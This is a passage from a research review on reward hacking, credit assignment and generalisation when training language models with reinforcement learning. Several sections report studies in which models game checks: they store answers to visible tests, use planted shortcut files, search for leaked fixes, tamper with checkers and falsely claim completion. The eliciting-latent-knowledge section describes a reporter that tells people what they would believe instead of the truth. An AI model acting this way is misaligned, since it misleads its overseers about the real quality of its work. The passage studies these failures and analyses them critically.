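Both studies examined flaws the judge already had. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known flaws by adding a bonus to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner where the feature had appeared more often in good answers early in training, which suggests that policies first find the flaws that correlate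 with real quality. In the other two settings it never found the bonus, perhaps because the rewarded feature was too rare in its ordinary answers.

### Visible tests and hidden tests

Software allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can keep some tests hidden. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a parser for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines in the researchers' own solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that each cover a single feature. Hidden tests check combinations of these features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test might check all three in one query. The specification calls for these combinations, and the researchers' own solution passes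 both sets of tests.

The researchers define the reward hacking gap as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. They ran OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode with several models, for a total of about 2,000 runs. Nearly every combination passed almost all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely.

The gap grew with the size of the task, measured by the length of the researchers' solution. The 90th-percentile gap, the level below which nine runs in ten fall, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. The average gap also rose. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. However, size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

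Selecting for an imperfect score can favour a worse program. In one run, an agent building a compiler wrote a genuine one that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it produced a program that only stored the answers to the visible tests. This program passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever version had the higher visible score, so it chose this program over the real compiler.

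Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, but an agent could also fail the hidden tests because it can't make a large program work. Visible scores are close to 100 per cent for every model, so the gap nearly equals the failure rate on hidden tests. Large programs have more combinations to get wrong, so that failure rate would grow with size even if no agent ever took a shortcut. If inability explains the gap, weaker models should also have larger gaps, as Zhao and colleagues found. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Countdown-Code* that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of hacking, since an ordinary bug has the same effect.

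SpecBench contains some evidence for each reading. The researchers inspected the programs and found few deliberate exploits. Far more often, the agent had written each feature separately and never built the shared structure that would let them work together. The researchers also added tests of feature combinations to the visible set. On one database task the gap fell from 35 to 9 points, so the agent had the ability there and lacked only the signal. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed, which points to inability.

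A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, for a project unrelated to SpecBench, passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones. The 14.5-point gap can't come from gaming the visible tests, because nobody had used them to develop the compiler. Nearly all of it arose because the compiler accepted invalid programs, and the project's own test suite contained only valid ones. An agent can therefore miss a requirement because no test covers it.

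The gap is best read as a measure of how far visible tests overstate a program's quality, whatever the cause. Anyone who relies on those tests would reward the broken database as highly as a working one. The gap doesn't establish that optimisation made the programs worse, or that agents cheat more on larger tasks.

An earlier study by the same team, reprinted with SpecBench, isolates the effect of optimisation better because it follows the same tasks over time. Agents repeatedly rewrote small pieces of graphics-processor code to run faster when tested alone, and the researchers checked whether whole training jobs ran faster too. The success rate on the small pieces exceeded the success rate on whole jobs by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. Some of this gap is probably harmless, since a genuine improvement to a small component may be too slight to speed up the whole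 job, but the extra steps clearly produced much more apparent progress than real progress.

### When honest work stops paying

A flawed reward signal can work worse on harder tasks even if the flaw stays the same. Suppose an honest attempt earns the reward with probability p and a shortcut earns it with probability q = 0.3. On an easy exercise p might be 0.95, so the shortcut is a poor choice. On a hard task p might be 0.05, and the shortcut then earns the reward six times as often as an honest attempt. Training that responds only to the reward will favour the shortcut. This assumes that q is the same on both tasks, which need not be true.

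Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, varied difficulty directly in three puzzles: Wordle (guessing a hidden word), the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle. Each puzzle had five levels, made harder by allowing fewer guesses, adding discs or shuffling the tiles more. They also planted shortcuts in the surrounding files so that a program could record with certainty whether a model had used one. Each of five models played every puzzle ten times at each level, for a total of 750 games.

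For most models and puzzles, the models took the shortcut steadily more often as difficulty increased. The researchers varied the difficulty by changing one setting of the same game, which makes the result much easier to interpret than a comparison between benchmarks. In a separate test, they made the shortcut harder to find, and the models used it less. Two of the five models took it every time when the prompt gave its location and never when they had to look for it. Both results fit the argument about p and q.

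The experiment was small, with only ten games per setting, and opening a planted file counted as hacking even if the model was only exploring. The ordinary prompts didn't forbid looking at other files. Explicitly prohibiting hacking lowered the rate for every model, but not to zero. Because the models were already trained, the experiment shows what they do when honest play gets harder, but not what training on hard puzzles would teach them.

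Impossible tasks are the extreme case, because p is zero and any reward must come from a shortcut. Khalifa and colleagues report that leading models cheated at rates of up to 76 per cent on ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark whose tests contradict the instructions. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 that also come from impossible coding tasks. One figure measures attempted cheating and the other measures false reports of completion, so they can't be used to rank the models, and both companies have since released newer ones. Because all these tasks are impossible, they don't show whether cheating begins when a task is slightly too hard or only when it is hopeless.

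Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, studied difficult tasks that do have solutions. Nine models each made three attempts at 20 real problems from large open-source projects such as the Linux kernel. Gui removed every copy of the official fix from the environment, so searching for it could not succeed. Nearly every model searched anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled, and more models tended to search on harder tasks. Gui measures difficulty by how much scores varied between attempts. This is a rough measure, because scores would vary as little on a task that models always fail as on one they always solve.

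Claude Opus 4.8, the only Claude model in the study, was the exception. The study flagged it on one of 20 tasks, and Gui regards that behaviour as ordinary engineering. This is good evidence that a capable model need not behave like the others when a task is hard, but 60 attempts by one model are limited evidence about recent Claude models in general. The comparison did not include OpenAI's models.

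Gui believes that the other models were trained in environments that leaked answers, and so learned to search for them. That would explain why they keep searching when there is nothing to find, but Gui observed the models only after training.

### Flaws that training doesn't exploit

Khalifa and colleagues trained models and found that a flaw in the signal is not always enough to make a model exploit it. In their task, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. A small program checks the answer, but the model can also earn the reward by tampering with the check or the problem. The researchers can verify the arithmetic separately, so they know when this happens.

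Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle, although the same loophole was open to them. When the researchers first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, several that had not cheated before learned to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one cheated in 96 per cent of cases by the end. About 1.2 per cent of these solutions were cheats, typically where o4-mini had failed to find an honest answer. Removing them before fine-tuning kept the cheating rate near zero.

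Training can amplify an exploit only after the policy has come across it, and two policies never found the planted bonuses. The data from earlier training stages therefore matters as much as the reward. Difficulty also causes harm in a second way, because a teacher that cheats only when it is stuck will leave most of its bad examples on the hardest problems.

The trained models' behaviour on other coding problems seems to contradict the link between difficulty and cheating. The table shows their hacking rates on HumanEval, a set of short exercises, and on a harder set from the practice site LeetCode. An AI monitor checked the solutions that passed the visible tests, and the hacking rate is the share it judged to be exploits.

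| Model after reinforcement learning | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Khalifa and colleagues suggest that exploits are harder to carry out on LeetCode, so q falls as well as p. This is plausible, but the rate leaves out failed exploits, so we can't tell from it whether the models tried less often or succeeded less often. The two sets also differ in more than difficulty, so the puzzles of Roth and colleagues are a better test of its effect. The LeetCode comparison is a reminder that harder tasks aren't always as easy to cheat on as easier ones.

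*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a developer can push q down. It contains 20 software projects that would each take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Thirteen combinations of agent and model attempted every project five times, for 1,300 attempts in total, and no combination completed more than 30 per cent. An AI judge examined every attempt for signs of cheating. In 13.8 per cent the agent took at least one step towards an exploit, and in 10.2 per cent it submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the checks. None of those 132 submissions earned the reward.

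This took a lot of preparation. Before accepting a project, the team had an agent search for ways to cheat on it, then fixed the ones it found. Most projects had several kinds of check, and the final scoring used hidden checks. The audit could miss exploits that left no trace, so the researchers describe their cheating rates as lower bounds. The checks might have missed those exploits too. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that long tasks can't have trustworthy signals.

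The study is weaker evidence about how cheating changes with task length, because it has no short tasks for comparison. The rates also depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26 per cent of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5 per cent. On impossible tasks, Opus 4.7 had tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, so a low rate in one setting does not reliably predict a low rate in another.

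The checks might not hold up as well in training either. If each bypass had an independent 2 per cent chance of working, 132 in a row would still fail about 7 per cent of the time. Training also makes far more attempts than an evaluation. The coding run described at the start of this report scored 786,432 programs. If a tenth of them contained a bypass and only one bypass in a thousand worked, the optimiser would still reward about 80 such programs, and each reward would make the next bypass more likely.

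## Credit assignment when one reward covers a long task

A reward can be accurate and still teach a model very little. Suppose the hospital has a flawless test for its appointment system. An agent works on the system for 200 steps, makes one bad decision at step 3 about how to store appointments, and fails the test. The reward of zero is correct, but it doesn't show that step 3 was the problem. Credit assignment means working out which steps of an attempt deserve credit or blame for its result.

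Credit assignment has become harder as tasks have grown longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the subject, reports that a model typically writes 500 to 30,000 tokens on a mathematics problem before it gets a score. An agent may take more than 100 turns and process several hundred thousand tokens before it gets one.

### How one score reaches every token

Reinforcement learning for language models usually follows the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises the average reward fastest. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write it as

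∇J = the average, over attempts, of Σ_t A_t · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t).

Here J is the average reward, and π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy takes action a_t given s_t, everything it has seen up to step t. The term ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) is the change to the weights that makes this action more likely. The advantage A_t sets how strongly to apply that change, and a negative advantage reverses it. The formula adds up the changes for all steps.

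Ideally, A_t would measure how much better the action was than what the policy usually does in the same situation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method in the earlier coding example, uses a much cruder measure. It subtracts the group's average reward from the whole attempt's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token in the attempt. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, each of its tokens gets an advantage of about +2.6, and each token of the seven failures gets about −0.4.

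*Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the two errors that result. Training reinforces useless steps in successful attempts and suppresses good steps in failed ones. For example, if an agent opens the same file five times before it finds and fixes a bug, training makes all five openings more likely. If another agent finds the bug at once but breaks something else while fixing it, training makes the correct diagnosis less likely.

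Over enough attempts, these errors cancel. A useless step appears in failures as well as successes, so training raises and lowers its probability about equally, while a good step appears more often in successes. But a single good step on a long task may raise the chance of success only slightly, and it can take a very large number of attempts to detect the difference.

### When every attempt fails

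Suppose a task has T steps, each step independently goes right 95 per cent of the time, and one wrong step ruins the attempt. The chance of success is then p = 0.95^T. GRPO learns from a group of attempts only if some succeed and some fail, because otherwise every advantage is zero. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) gives the chance that a group of G attempts provides no signal as p^G + (1 − p)^G. The table uses G = 8.

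| Steps in the task | Attempts that succeed, per cent | Groups with a learning signal, per cent | Correct steps in an average failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 98 | 8.8 of 10 |
| 50 | 7.7 | 47 | 47.3 of 50 |
| 200 | 0.0035 | 0.03 | 190 of 200 |

At 200 steps, it takes about 3,600 groups on average to find one with a success in it. A run the size of the coding run described earlier (786,432 attempts) would contain about 28 successes. When a group does have a signal, training still discourages many correct steps. In a failed attempt at the 50-step task, it discourages all 50 steps, about 47 of which were correct (last column).

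In practice, groups of sampled solutions often give no signal either. Agrawal and colleagues measured how often small Qwen2.5 models got no reward for any of their sampled solutions to a problem. The 1.5-billion-parameter model got none on 46 per cent of the problems in MATH and 83 per cent of those in DAPO-MATH, a harder collection. After one pass of GRPO training, the figures were still 40 and 78 per cent. They add that such problems can do harm if training also penalises moving away from the starting model, because the penalty is then the only thing changing the weights and may undo earlier learning.

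The assumption that one wrong step makes the whole task fail is too strict for most work, since agents can notice and repair mistakes. If the agent repaired half of its wrong steps, the chance of a useful group would rise from 47 to 93 per cent at 50 steps, and from 0.03 to about 5 per cent at 200. With 99.75 per cent reliability per step, a 200-step task would be as good for training as the 10-step task in the table. Whether a group has a signal therefore depends on how often attempts succeed, and length matters only because it tends to make success rarer. This helps explain why the Sudoku experiment described earlier began with imitation, since reinforcement learning needed some successes to learn from.

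### Length and noise

According to Zhang's survey, which first appeared in April 2026, the variance of the policy gradient depends on the baseline, the distribution of attempts and how the actions' contributions vary together, and it follows no "universal horizon-only multiplier". This in effect corrects an earlier passage in the survey, though Zhang does not mark it as a correction. In that passage, Zhang writes that the gradient gets noisier in proportion to a task's length, and estimates that the signal for each action is roughly 100 times worse over 100 turns than over one.

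The 95 per cent example shows that the later passage is right. The simple rule multiplies the number of steps by the variance of the reward, which is p(1 − p) when the reward is 0 or 1. The product is 2.4 at 10 steps, 3.6 at 50 and 0.007 at 200. At 200 steps the gradient has very little noise because nearly every reward is zero, but it also contains almost no information.

Zhang also describes an "echo trap" in RAGEN, a 2025 framework for training agents. Agents that received one reward per episode began to repeat themselves, for instance by calling the same tool with the same inputs. RAGEN's developers attribute this to a reward signal too noisy to distinguish productive actions from redundant ones. The finding shows that training on a single final reward can lead to repetition, but not how the risk changes with task length. Zhang treats it as evidence from one study, not a general law.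 Agents might also become repetitive because they settled early on a safe routine and stopped exploring.

### Estimating the value of each step

The classical remedy is a value function, a model that estimates how much reward the policy will eventually get from a given point. If the estimated chance of success is 40 per cent before a step and 70 per cent after it, the step gets a credit of +0.3. If the next step cuts the estimate to 10 per cent, that step gets −0.6. In symbols, the credit is

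r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where V is the estimate and r_t is any reward that arrives at step t itself.

PPO, the algorithm that Sun and colleagues used for their mathematics models, trains a value function alongside the policy. Tan and colleagues point out that a value function as large as the policy needs a lot of memory, and that its estimates are often badly biased when tasks are long and rewards are rare. The value function also has to learn from the same few successes as the policy. If no attempt has ever succeeded, its best estimate is zero everywhere, so every step gets zero credit.

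Another way to estimate the value of a point in an attempt is to return to it, let the policy continue several times, and average the results. This is fairly easy in mathematics, because software can feed a half-written solution back to the model. It is much harder for an agent that has already sent an email or changed a database, unless the whole environment can be restored.

GiGPO, a 2025 method, avoids these extra runs by finding the same situation in different attempts and comparing what happened next. If several attempts reach the same page of a shop, the method can compare those that chose a size first with those that went straight to the checkout. Huo and colleagues cite results on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a heated mug on a table. A 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 90.9 per cent of tasks after training with GiGPO and 77.9 per cent after training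 with GRPO. But the method needs situations to recur, and two attempts to build a hospital system will rarely arrive at identical code.

Both kinds of comparison also assume that situations that look the same are the same. Zhang proves that the record of an attempt can contain too little information to show even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent uses one of two search tools, depending on a hidden setting of a website, and always succeeds. Perhaps the first tool would have worked under either setting and the second only under the setting where the agent used it, or perhaps the reverse. The records are identical either way, so no method that uses only the records can determine which tool deserves more credit. Restoring the site to its earlier state and trying the other tool would show which is true.

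### FACTOR and the length of episodes

*How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines a value function with restored states. Its method, FACTOR, returns to up to two saved points in each attempt, runs four short continuations from each, and trains a small value function on the results. A further stage divides each action's credit among its tokens.

The credits for an attempt add up exactly to its overall advantage. If the value function's estimate for a situation is 0.2 too high, the step that leads into it gets 0.2 too much credit and the next step gets 0.2 too little. Such errors shift credit between neighbouring steps, but they can't make a failed attempt look good overall.

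The main comparison was with SERL, which starts from one advantage for the whole attempt and adjusts it token by token. With a 7-billion-parameter model, FACTOR's average over three training runs was higher by 2.2 percentage points on ALFWorld, 2.4 on the simulated shop WebShop, and 4.2 on ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments and has the longest episodes. The researchers also grouped the ALFWorld results by the number of actions in an episode, and the table gives the success rates in per cent.

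| Actions in the episode | Share of episodes | SERL | FACTOR | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 18 | 94.2 | 94.6 | 0.4 |
| 6–10 | 34 | 92.1 | 93.5 | 1.4 |
| 11–20 | 31 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 3.4 |
| 21 or more | 17 | 82.6 | 88.2 | 5.6 |

We would expect this pattern if precise credit matters more on longer tasks, but it comes from a single training run of each method. The methods' results differed on only nine of the 134 test games, and FACTOR did better on seven of those. Episode length also depends on the agent, because a better agent may finish sooner, so the rows may not compare the same games.

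In another test, Ma and colleagues shuffled the credits at random among the actions of each attempt. Success fell by 4.0 points on ScienceWorld and 1.2 on ALFWorld, but not at all on WebShop. Putting credit on the right action seems to have mattered most on ScienceWorld, which has the longest episodes. This supports the credit-assignment explanation better than the division by episode length does. The method needs environments that software can restore, 3.5 times as many interactions with them, and about 25 per cent more training time.

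### Looking back from the result

Hindsight methods use the outcome of an attempt to reassess its steps. HCAPO, a method from Tan and colleagues, adds the successful result to the model's prompt and scores each action the model took by the probability the model now assigns to it. It then divides each score by the average for the attempt. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, for example, give ratios of 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5. HCAPO multiplies the attempt's reward by each ratio to get a separate value for each action, then standardises these values and adds them to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

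This needs no second model and no restored states. Tan and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 91.4 per cent on ALFWorld, compared with 77.6 per cent under GRPO, and 73.8 per cent on WebShop, compared with 66.1 per cent.

But the ratio only roughly measures an action's contribution. In the original theory of hindsight credit, it compares the probability of an action with and without knowledge of the outcome. HCAPO instead compares the action with the other actions in the attempt, so a predictable action, such as opening a microwave after walking up to it, can score highly whether or not it mattered. HCAPO also multiplies the ratio by the reward, so every step in a failed attempt with zero reward gets zero, and the good steps stay suppressed.

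Huo and colleagues score actions using the environment's text feedback. In ALFWorld, their method lowers an action's score if the feedback is "Nothing happens" and raises it if the feedback is something like "You pick up" followed by an object. It also lowers the scores for a run of actions without progress. These scores are easy to compute and don't depend on a model's opinion, but somebody has to list the relevant phrases for each environment, and few real tasks give such clear feedback. The method also multiplies the attempt's return by these scores, so it can't distinguish between the steps of an attempt that earned no reward.

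### Process and outcome supervision

Outcome supervision scores only the final result, while process supervision scores the individual steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared them on grade-school word problems. The two methods gave similar error rates on final answers, and outcome labels took less work. Getting the steps right as well required step-level feedback or a reward model that imitated it. In the paper's best system, 3.4 per cent of the solutions with correct answers contained faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0 per cent for the previous best.

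Lightman and colleagues made a stronger case for process supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labelled about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions to MATH problems. A reward model trained on these labels then chose among many solutions to each problem, and its choice was correct 78 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers. The experiment used the reward models only to choose between solutions, not to train the model that wrote the solutions.

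In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason at length largely from rewards for correct final answers. Its developers had tried step-level reward models but abandoned them, giving three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labels don't scale. Finally, a learned reward model is prone to reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up takes more computing and complicates the process. Zhang reports that the model's solutions to one set of competition problems average about 23,000 tokens, so a single final reward can teach long reasoning when enough attempts succeed.

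Researchers have since returned to step-level reward models, often to supplement final rewards. Agrawal and colleagues' method, VeriGate, trains on final answers whenever a group of attempts contains both successes and failures, and uses step scores only when every attempt has failed. A step's credit is the sum of its own score and those of all later steps, relative to the group's average. The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy, in per cent, on grade-school problems (GSM8K), a sample of MATH, and a small set of competition problems (AMC).

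| Training signal | GSM8K | MATH sample | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only (GRPO) | 71.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 |
| All step scores multiplied into one reward | 31.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 |
| Separate step scores on every problem | 67.7 | 34.0 | 7.2 |
| Separate step scores only when all attempts fail (VeriGate) | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.7 |

Replacing accurate final rewards with step scores made this model worse on all three sets, and collapsing the scores into one number did far more damage. The 7-billion-parameter model was much less sensitive, scoring 92.0 per cent on GSM8K with the collapsed reward and 92.3 with final-answer rewards. VeriGate's own advantage is modest, averaging about 3 percentage points for the smaller model. The reported improvement of about 20 per cent is an average of relative gains over six test sets, and AMC accounts for most of it.

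The collapsed reward failed because the policy learned to get high scores from the step-level model used in training without solving the problems. Its solutions received an average score of 0.51 from that model but only 0.03 from a different step-level model. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.20 and 0.14 on the same two models. Both policies were correct less than 2 per cent of the time in this test, so the higher training score brought no real improvement.

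VeriGate limits this damage by using the step-level model only when every attempt at a problem fails, but those problems are usually the hard ones. Agrawal and colleagues found that the same model's scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH but much less well on DAPO-MATH, where many correct solutions got low scores. Pandit and colleagues found that a larger model from the same family did far worse on proofs that were harder and more strictly marked. The step scores are therefore likely to be least reliable on the problems where VeriGate uses them.

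### A judge for every action

An agent's steps are harder to score than lines of mathematics because, as Zhang notes, whether a search query was a good idea depends on what the search returns. A judge that reads the whole record after the attempt has those results.

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) tested the decision model Jev in three roles. As an actor, choosing each action itself, Jev completed only 42.9 per cent of ALFWorld tasks. It did worst when one goal had to come before another, as when it had to heat a mug before putting it on a table. In 116 situations where the agent stood at the destination with an object it had not yet heated, cooled or cleaned, Jev gave a probability of 64 per cent to putting the object down at once and 15 per cent to working on the missing step. When the researchers removed the placement goal, Jev gave the missing step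 78 per cent. So Jev could identify the necessary step, but usually failed to choose it when it could pursue an easier goal immediately.

As a judge, Jev scored the actions in finished records, and its scores depended on how much of the record it read. In one episode, an agent put a mug in a cabinet, took it out again, heated it and put it back. When Jev read only as far as each action, it gave the premature placement 0.79 and opening the microwave 0.20. When it read the whole record, the score for the placement fell to 0.60 and the score for opening the microwave rose to 0.76.

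The wording of the question also mattered. Liu and colleagues asked either whether the task would succeed after an action or whether the action had helped. When Jev could read the whole record, the first question had the same answer for every action. Within an attempt, actions that achieved part of the goal scored only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing when the first question was used, compared with 0.36 higher for the second.

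Jev acted as a teacher, scoring every action of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy during training. Each action's advantage was its GRPO advantage plus half the difference between its score and the group average. The table gives the trained policies' success rates in per cent.

| What Jev read | What Jev answered | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record up to the action | Will the task succeed? | 79.0 | 67.7 |
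| Record up to the action | Did the action help? | 78.3 | 66.6 |
| Whole record | Will the task succeed? | 69.3 | 68.3 |
| Whole record | Did the action help? | 82.9 | 71.4 |
| No judge (GRPO) | – | 72.8 | 56.8 |

A model that chooses actions poorly can therefore still be a useful teacher. Each training run cost between 22 and 30 dollars. The comparison among the four judged policies is the most informative, because they differ only in the input Jev received and the question it had to answer. The comparison's main weakness is that the researchers evaluated each trained policy three times but don't report repeated training runs, so some of the differences could be chance. No episode had more than 30 actions.

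The comparison with GRPO is less secure, because Liu and colleagues took those figures from another paper. Huo and colleagues cite different GRPO results for the same model, 77.9 per cent on ALFWorld and 71.4 per cent on WebShop. Against these figures, the gain on ALFWorld halves and the gain on WebShop disappears. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they cite 83.3 per cent for GRPO on ALFWorld, which is still well below HCAPO's result, and 75.0 per cent on WebShop, which is above it. Different limits on episode length and other details of the set-up may explain part of the discrepancy. But gains over a copied baseline can easily be smaller than they look, and FACTOR's gains are more trustworthy because Ma and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves.

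Scoring each action also reintroduces evaluator error into training that had an accurate reward. When all eight attempts at a task fail, the GRPO advantage is zero, and the judge's scores are the only signal about quality. On the 200-step task in the earlier example, that would happen in nearly every group. But the scores can be wrong. Even with the whole record, Jev gave 0.60 to putting the cold mug in the cabinet and only 0.50 to walking to the microwave. A policy trained on such scores could learn moves that only look like progress. Longer tasks would make this worse, since many judges become less accurate on long records.

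Errors in credit assignment may be hard to detect. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of work on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn that the step-level signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If a developer uses similar judges for both, an agent that has learned only to look productive will do well in both. A reliable check of the final result would expose the problem, but many long tasks lack one.

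## What a model learns from easy examples

A model can learn the wrong rule even when every training score is correct and every step gets the right credit. According to the distribution-shift account, supervision fails on hard tasks because several rules fit all the easy cases but give different answers on hard ones, and the training scores don't favour the intended rule.

### Truth and what a person would believe

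*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor uses a camera's view and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

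The predictor can predict what a tampered camera will show, so it must in some sense represent the tampering. The researchers therefore want to train a reporter, an extra component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand, so the obvious plan is to train the reporter on those and hope that it also answers honestly in situations they don't understand.

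Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. The table shows their answers to the question about the diamond.

| Situation | Truth | A person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
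|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | No | No | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens, and its edges show | No | No | No | No |
| A thief feeds the camera a flawless false picture | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The training set contains only cases like the first three rows. Both reporters get perfect scores on it, and would still do so if more cases of the same kind were added. Labelling mistakes make matters worse, because training would then favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 2 per cent of the training cases, the direct translator's answers differ from 2 per cent of the labels, while a perfect human simulator's answers match them all.

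Christiano and colleagues are making a worst-case argument. They want a training method for which nobody can think of a counterexample, so they reject any proposal with one plausible failure. They also find it plausible that training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor already models the situation. Their argument shows that correct answers on easy cases don't guarantee honest answers on hard ones, but they don't estimate how often a model would give the first without the second.

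Some proposals add a second training pressure to favour the translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one that rewards reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's internal state. A human simulator seems to need little from that state beyond the predicted video. But it could use the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider. Its answers would then vary with the predictor's state without revealing what had happened.

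### Which rule training selects

When two rules earn the same reward, the model's starting tendencies may decide between them. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a policy that is a mixture of fixed rules. It uses rule i with probability w_i, which is proportional to e^(η_i), and the rule earns an average reward of r_i on the training tasks. Training that follows the gradient of the average reward changes each η_i at the rate

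w_i · (r_i − r̄),

where r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture.

Suppose the policy starts with a 50 per cent chance of acting as a human simulator, 30 per cent of acting as a direct translator, and 20 per cent of following a useless rule. The simulator and the translator both earn 1 on easy cases and the useless rule earns 0, so the average reward r̄ is 0.8. The probabilities then change at rates of 0.10 for the simulator, 0.06 for the translator and −0.16 for the useless rule. The simulator's lead over the translator grows although both earn the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that this happens whenever one of the best-scoring rules starts ahead of another. In a real network, training also changes the rules themselves, so the calculation illustrates a possible mechanism but can't be used for prediction.

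They then built the mechanism into a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. They fine-tuned it to answer as one of two personas, each about half the time. One persona correctly answered questions marked A and refused those marked B, and the other did the reverse. The same questions appeared under both marks. Reinforcement learning on the A questions raised accuracy on them from 40 to 63 per cent and cut accuracy on the B questions from 40 per cent to zero. The model could still answer the B questions, but training had selected the persona that refused them.

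In another version, tasks were marked with years. After training on tasks marked 2025, the model still underperformed on those marked 2026, and further training on tasks marked 2026 did not improve its performance on those marked 2027. The researchers deliberately built in these split rules, so the experiments show only that such failures are possible.

An older study suggests which rules real models start with. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to choose which of two responses better follows an instruction, then tested them under 69 distribution shifts. Their main model was LLaMA-30B. Many of the shifts were simply large differences between the training and test data, and the reward models often still chose correctly. After training on Python programming, for example, LLaMA-30B chose correctly on 84 per cent of questions about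 American history.

Other shifts separated instruction-following from the features that usually accompany it. One set of prompts told the responder not to do something but mentioned a reward, such as $100, for doing it anyway. The reward models often scored the disobedient response higher. When an instruction asked for a wrong answer, they tended to score the correct answer higher. In ordinary training data, the responses that follow the instruction are mostly the same ones that sound like a helpful person on the internet.

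Clymer and colleagues compared the trained model with a rule that always chooses the response that is more predictable to a language model. The trained model agreed with this rule on 70 per cent of the test examples but chose the correct response on only 66 per cent, so its choices followed predictability slightly more closely than they followed the task it had trained on. It probably hadn't just learned predictability as a shortcut from the training data, because the rule's accuracy on a training set correlated only weakly (0.2) with how much the rule's and the model's later mistakes overlapped. The researchers suggest instead that models more readily learn features that are common in pre-training text, but consider their evidence for this weak.

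Larger models did better on shifts that were merely large, but on average they did no better on shifts designed to separate the rules. The researchers picked 15 shifts for their benchmark, partly because ordinary fine-tuning did badly on them, and the best method scored close to or below chance on six. These models are now very old, and current ones may well ignore the $100. The study still shows that a reward model can transfer to very different subjects without having learned the intended standard.

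### Looking for the truth inside a model

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, to predict something such as whether a statement is true. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested whether probes trained on easy questions can find the truth on hard ones when the model's own answers are wrong.

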